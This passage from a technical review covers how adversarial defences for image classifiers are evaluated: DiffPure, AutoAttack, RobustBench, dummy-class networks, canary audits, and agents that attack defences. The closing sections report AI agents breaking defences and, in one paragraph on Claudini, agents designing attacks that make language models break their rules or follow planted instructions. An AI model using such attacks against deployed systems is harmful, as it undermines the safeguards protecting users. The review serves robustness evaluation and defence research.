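where η is standard Gaussian noise, and then has the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. The idea is that the noise drowns the perturbation but leaves enough of the picture to restore. With a common noise schedule and the setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the dog.

DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier. Nie and colleagues initially reported 70.64% robust accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than five points above the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data.

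Computing a gradient through DiffPure is difficult because removing the noise takes about 100 runs of a large network, and ordinary back-propagation has to store the intermediate results of every run. Many earlier tests of purification avoided this problem by using BPDA with the identity function. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

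Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long noise-removal process with one of fewer, longer steps and computed the gradient directly through it. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint gradient, and 46.84% with the new gradient. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

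Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the gradient of the full process by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the others. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 random draws at each. Doubling either number made no real difference, so the attack had probably converged. Their comparison of tests of DiffPure shows how much the result depends on the attack:

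| Test | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues' main test (adjoint gradient) | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's method | 51.13% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |

The figure for Lee and Kim's method differs from the 46.84% they reported, so the rows don't all describe exactly the same system. The trend is still clear, and the last row is close to the 44.04% figure for Mądry's 2017 network.

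Some of the remaining robustness has a cause other than bad gradients. Li and colleagues also tried removing the noise in a single step, without adding new randomness. The gradient through one step is easy to compute, yet robust accuracy was 41.41%, about the same as with 100 steps of the same method.

Later work questioned how researchers score a defence whose answers vary randomly. If a purified image gets a wrong label 30% of the time, a single test usually counts the defence as successful. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of fooling it at least once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) concludes that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for its randomness and for repeated submissions. This standard is severe, because DiffPure also sometimes mislabels clean images, and a defender could take a vote over several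 purified copies. The vote would make an already slow defence several times slower.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found a weakness in EOT. When different random draws require conflicting changes to the image, the average change can work poorly for all of them, so their attack concentrates on the draws for which the system is easiest to fool. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weakened DiffPure-style defence that used only nine steps. On 64 images that the system initially classified correctly, the estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 PGD steps was 14.1% (nine images).

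Testing practice has improved since 2022, but not everywhere. *NADD* (2026), a purification method, uses a diffusion model short enough to allow full gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still relies on BPDA with the identity function for its adaptive attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why that can mislead. The identity function approximates blurring and JPEG compression well because they leave a clean image almost unchanged, but a diffusion model makes larger, structured changes even to clean images.

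### Why weak tests look convincing

An attack can fail because the defence works or because the attack is flawed, and its success rate alone doesn't show which. A programmer whose classifier scores 10% will look for a mistake, but a mistake in an attack makes the defence look better, so the defence's designers have less reason to look for one. One of the thirteen defences came with an implementation of PGD that left out the sign function. With cross-entropy as the loss, that attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time, compared with 32% for a loss based on logits. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem because this gap was unusually large, and they traced it to the missing sign function. Without it, PGD barely changes the input when the gradient is tiny.

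A defender also has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack, so surviving the attacks that defeated earlier defences is poor evidence that a new defence is robust. Researchers still often copy those attacks without adapting them. The ME-Net paper, for example, used BPDA to test a defence that deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image. It restarted the attack several times but didn't average over the randomness within each step. Averaging over 40 draws lowered the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

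Attacking DiffPure with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 rounds of noise removal per draw takes 400,000 runs of the diffusion model per image, not counting the backward passes. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues each tested only 512 images. A designer who saves time by using fewer steps or draws gets a higher measured robust accuracy.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Re-testing is slow if the designers haven't released their code. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

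### Checks that expose a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist for finding such mistakes. Many of its checks compare two attacks, one of which should be stronger. Some of the re-tested defences failed these checks.

| What should happen | Where it didn't |
|---|---|
| White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones. | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another network. |
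| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference. | For ensemble diversity, going from 50 steps to 250 halved the accuracy. |
| With a very large budget, accuracy falls to the level of guessing. | Error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. |
| An attack with no budget always succeeds. | Defense-GAN's designers fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. |
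| Random search finds nothing that gradient attacks miss. | A few thousand random perturbations cut one defence's accuracy on digits to below 50%, though its designers had found gradient attacks ineffective. |
| An adaptive attack does better than one that ignores the defence. | For mixup inference on an adversarially trained network, the two gave similar results. |

Other checks help locate the fault. If a defence is random, the researcher can fix the random choices and confirm that the attack works. If it has several parts, they can remove the protective part and attack the rest. A new attack should also defeat a defence already known to be weak.

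According to the checklist itself, passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a defence works. It cites Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, as an example that doesn't meet every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat five warning signs from the 2018 study as a complete test. A defence that injects random noise can show none of these signs even when its apparent robustness comes from obfuscated gradients.

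### Defenders' replies

Some designers reply that the re-tests assume an attacker who knows too much. The designers of the input transformations attributed much of their defence's strength to random choices that the attacker can't see. One of the transformations rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, and Athalye and colleagues accept that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how this is done.

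*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but not to hide the method. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

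A defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still stop a weaker one. Li and colleagues also tested their improved version of DiffPure with transfer and query attacks because they consider these closer to practice. But a claim about weaker attackers also needs tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) ran such tests on nine defences, using black-box attackers of varying strength.

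Defenders could also reply that a successful attack takes a lot of computing time. The one in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, since a network doesn't become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right for a scientific measurement, but an operator whose attackers have little to gain could reasonably value the delay, even though faster hardware and better attacks will shorten it.

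The best argument for purification is that it doesn't depend on a particular kind of perturbation. Under ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 1, Nie and colleagues measured 70.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 19.2% for a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The DiffPure figure is probably too high, because the attack used the adjoint gradient. But Li and colleagues used stronger attacks and still found their version of purification much more robust than adversarial training to perturbations that the training hadn't covered.

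## AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of the thirteen defences they re-tested. Few new defences get that much attention from outsiders, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without adapting it to the defence. They presented it in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the published checklist could get misleading results, which they attributed to the need to choose new attack settings for every defence. They describe AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

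### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack runs these attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, also aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
4. Square Attack, the black-box random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

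On CIFAR-10, the nine labels are every label except the correct one. On datasets with more classes, the attacks use the nine incorrect labels that the model scores highest on the original image.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

With ordinary PGD, the attacker has to choose a step size, but Auto-PGD needs only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, so the early steps explore the whole budget. It then reviews its progress at checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if

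- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and hasn't found a higher loss since.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and the attack keeps its initial step size of 16/255 at the first checkpoint. If only 14 of the next 19 steps (74%) raise the loss, the attack halves the step size to 8/255 and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Each update combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous movement, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

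Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving 54.00% robust accuracy and the best single version of PGD leaving 54.84%.

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

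where z_y is the true label's logit. If the logits are 8 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 2 for "ship", the DLR of a dog photograph is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the label nor the DLR, so this loss avoids the rounding to zero that can stop PGD with cross-entropy. With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 48.53% on the same networks. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which compares the true label's logit with that of one chosen wrong label.

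### Combining the attacks image by image

Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly. One attack breaks images 1 to 40, and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60 images correct, so the average accuracy and the lower accuracy are both 60%. But an attacker who can try both attacks on every image breaks images 1 to 70, which leaves only 30 correct.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists averaging over attacks as one of the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. AutoAttack instead runs each attack only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, which also saves time.

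The table shows robust accuracy for Mądry's two networks and for three defences published in 2020 by the groups of Pang, Chan and Xiao. The last three rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry, digits | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
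| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The four attacks mostly break the same images. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, all four together lower accuracy by only 0.24 points more than the best one alone. Using several attacks mainly protects against one of them failing completely. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left Pang's network at 89.48% accuracy, and FAB broke no images on Xiao's. The DLR attack was the most reliable, since it came within 12 points of the best attack on every network.

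Croce and Hein tested 49 networks whose outputs don't involve randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the designers' figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that took much more computation. Several defences reported as the most robust of their time turned out to be less robust than Mądry's network from 2017.

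They also tested nine randomised networks, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make the network classify them correctly again. All nine networks scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### RobustBench's entry rules

Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its maintainers ask for a public paper and the network's weights, and they run the test themselves. A network must also satisfy three rules.

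| Rule | Reason | A defence it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. | Gradient attacks fail without them, and the remedies need adapting to each defence. | Thermometer encoding |
| The same image always gives the same output. | Randomness weakens standard attacks, and the robust accuracy itself varies from run to run. | Random resizing and padding |
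| The network doesn't run an optimisation while classifying. | Differentiating through the optimisation is very difficult or expensive. | Defense-GAN |

The rules roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break the rules and have no certificate often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them once there is a reliable standard test for such defences. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it. For example, the second rule excludes randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

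The rules also exclude the systems that cross-sample attacks exploit. RobustBench treats a classifier as a function that takes one image and returns a score for each label, but a network that uses batch statistics also needs the other images in the batch. Croce and colleagues add that test-time adaptation breaks the third rule, and they suggest a standard test for it as future work.

Admitting these networks wouldn't be enough, since AutoAttack checks only the labels of the images it alters. A standard test would have to specify the batch size, the share of malicious images and what the attacker can see, because the success rates of existing attacks depend heavily on all three.

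### When AutoAttack overestimates robustness

A defence can satisfy RobustBench's rules and still get an inaccurate score. Xiao's network uses k-Winners Take All, a defence designed to shatter gradients. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one.

A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a known warning sign, so AutoAttack now warns the user when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has reached, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit better attacks.

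A newer kind of defence directs AutoAttack towards the wrong goal. It adds a "dummy" class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. The network learns to classify attacked images of dogs as "dummy dog", which the system converts to "dog" in use. This approach is meant to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 6 for "dog", 2 for "dummy dog" and 1 for "cat", and an attack changes them to 2, 5 and 3. The attack succeeds by the usual standard because "dog" no longer has the highest logit, but the system still answers "dog". To make the system answer incorrectly, the attacker has to raise another class's logit above those of both "dog" and "dummy dog".

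Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that does this. It maximises

α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x, dummy of y), with α = 1/(1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_dummy))),

where z_dummy is the logit of the true label's dummy class and c controls how quickly the weight shifts. While "dog" has the higher logit, α is above ½ and the attack works mainly on lowering "dog". When "dummy dog" overtakes it, the weight shifts to "dummy dog". Yu and colleagues also rescale the logits to avoid the rounding problem.

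On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a leading dummy-class network had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. DAWA lowered this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a longer version that also tried specific wrong labels lowered it to 29.52%. Two other networks with dummy classes fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. Jung and Szyller measured 49.43% for a network of the same type as the first with ordinary adversarial training, though under a weaker attack. The dummy classes seem to have made the first network less robust while giving it a higher clean accuracy of 88.81%.

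Dummy-class networks appear to satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules, because they have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. Adding more steps or restarts to AutoAttack would be an inefficient fix, since its attacks would still optimise the wrong objective. DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's result within three steps.

### What happens during an attack

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeds on each image, so a network that PGD fools at the first step can score the same as one it fools only at the last. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attacks started from 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

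The two adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, but their average loss rose similarly during the attack and their gradients were similarly stable from step to step. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is robust. The number of steps before an image was misclassified separated the networks more clearly, but it depends on the step size and the random starting point, so it can't be compared between studies that use different settings. Durgule recommends recording such details in addition to robust accuracy.

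### Planting mislabelled images

An average can also hide weak spots. If a network has 50% robust accuracy, the successful attacks could need almost the whole perturbation budget or only a small part of it. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed looking for weak spots with canaries, which are training images that the tester deliberately mislabels. The idea comes from privacy research, where testers plant unusual records to find out how much a model reveals about its training data.

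Their audit works as follows:

1. Use a network trained on the original data to find training images that seem easy to push across a decision boundary.
2. Give each of these images the wrong label that the network considers most likely. A dog might become a "cat".
3. Train a new network with adversarial training on the altered data.
4. Among the canaries to which the new network gives the wrong label it was taught, count how many a PGD attack can return to their original label.

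To choose the images, Jung and Szyller computed

m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁,

where m(x) is the true label's logit minus that of the most likely wrong label. If the network were linear, this would be the smallest margin that an attacker could reach within the ℓ∞ budget ε. They picked the images with the lowest values, replacing 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 500 images.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries learned | Learned canaries returned to their original label |
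|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. With Mądry's method, 61% of the learned canaries had already returned to their original label at half the usual budget. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic failures.

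The 36.8% and 91.1% figures measure different things. The ordinary attack makes the network misclassify test images that it had classified correctly. The attack on a canary, such as a dog mislabelled as a cat, makes the network return to the correct label. A network can resist this only by classifying the dog as a cat throughout the perturbation budget, which is hardly a sign of robustness. If it has learned from thousands of other dogs that nearby images are dogs, one mislabelled image should change its predictions only in a small region, which a small perturbation should be enough to leave. A high recovery rate could therefore partly reflect good generalisation.

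The choice of images also contributes to the gap. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random for TRADES, the recovery rate was 52.27% and the ordinary attack success rate was 38.78%, which reduced the gap from about 26 percentage points to about 13. Only 17.6% of the random canaries were counted, because the network had not learned the wrong labels for the rest.

This restriction to learned canaries also affects the comparison between defences. The model trained with Mądry's method learned 337 of the 500 canaries, and 307 of those returned to their original label. The TRADES model learned 490, and 315 returned. The rates are almost the same across all 500 canaries, at 61% and 63%, but Mądry's method looks much weaker when only learned canaries are counted, at 91% against 64%.

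Mislabelled images are a fair test of how robust a network's memorised answers are, which could matter because real training sets contain labelling errors. They are a poor guide to the risk for correctly labelled images. Attacking the same borderline images with their original labels would test that risk more directly. Jung and Szyller also tried the audit on certified defences. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, but no attack succeeded inside a certified region.

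### Agents that attack defences

An adaptive attack can reveal weaknesses that AutoAttack misses, but someone has to design it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. For the first version, from March 2025, they used a filter and a language model to search more than 600,000 papers for image defences, then hand-picked 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google course, rewritten as exercises that are easy to analyse.

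An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. It breaks the defence if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. Even a perfect attacker might not break every defence by this standard. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

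| Attacker | Published | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. Its one-step attack then succeeded on 13 and its PGD attack on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way round them, which was the skill human experts had needed most when they re-tested defences. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

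Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. This probably didn't raise the scores much, since giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

These figures are old, and current agents would probably do considerably better than 37%. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the public record of the agents' attempts, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no scores for models newer than Opus 4 appear to be public as of early December 2026.

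In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. The paper suggests using such agents to probe each defence's weaknesses instead of running a fixed set of attacks. If this works for image classifiers too, adaptive tests could become almost as easy to run as AutoAttack.
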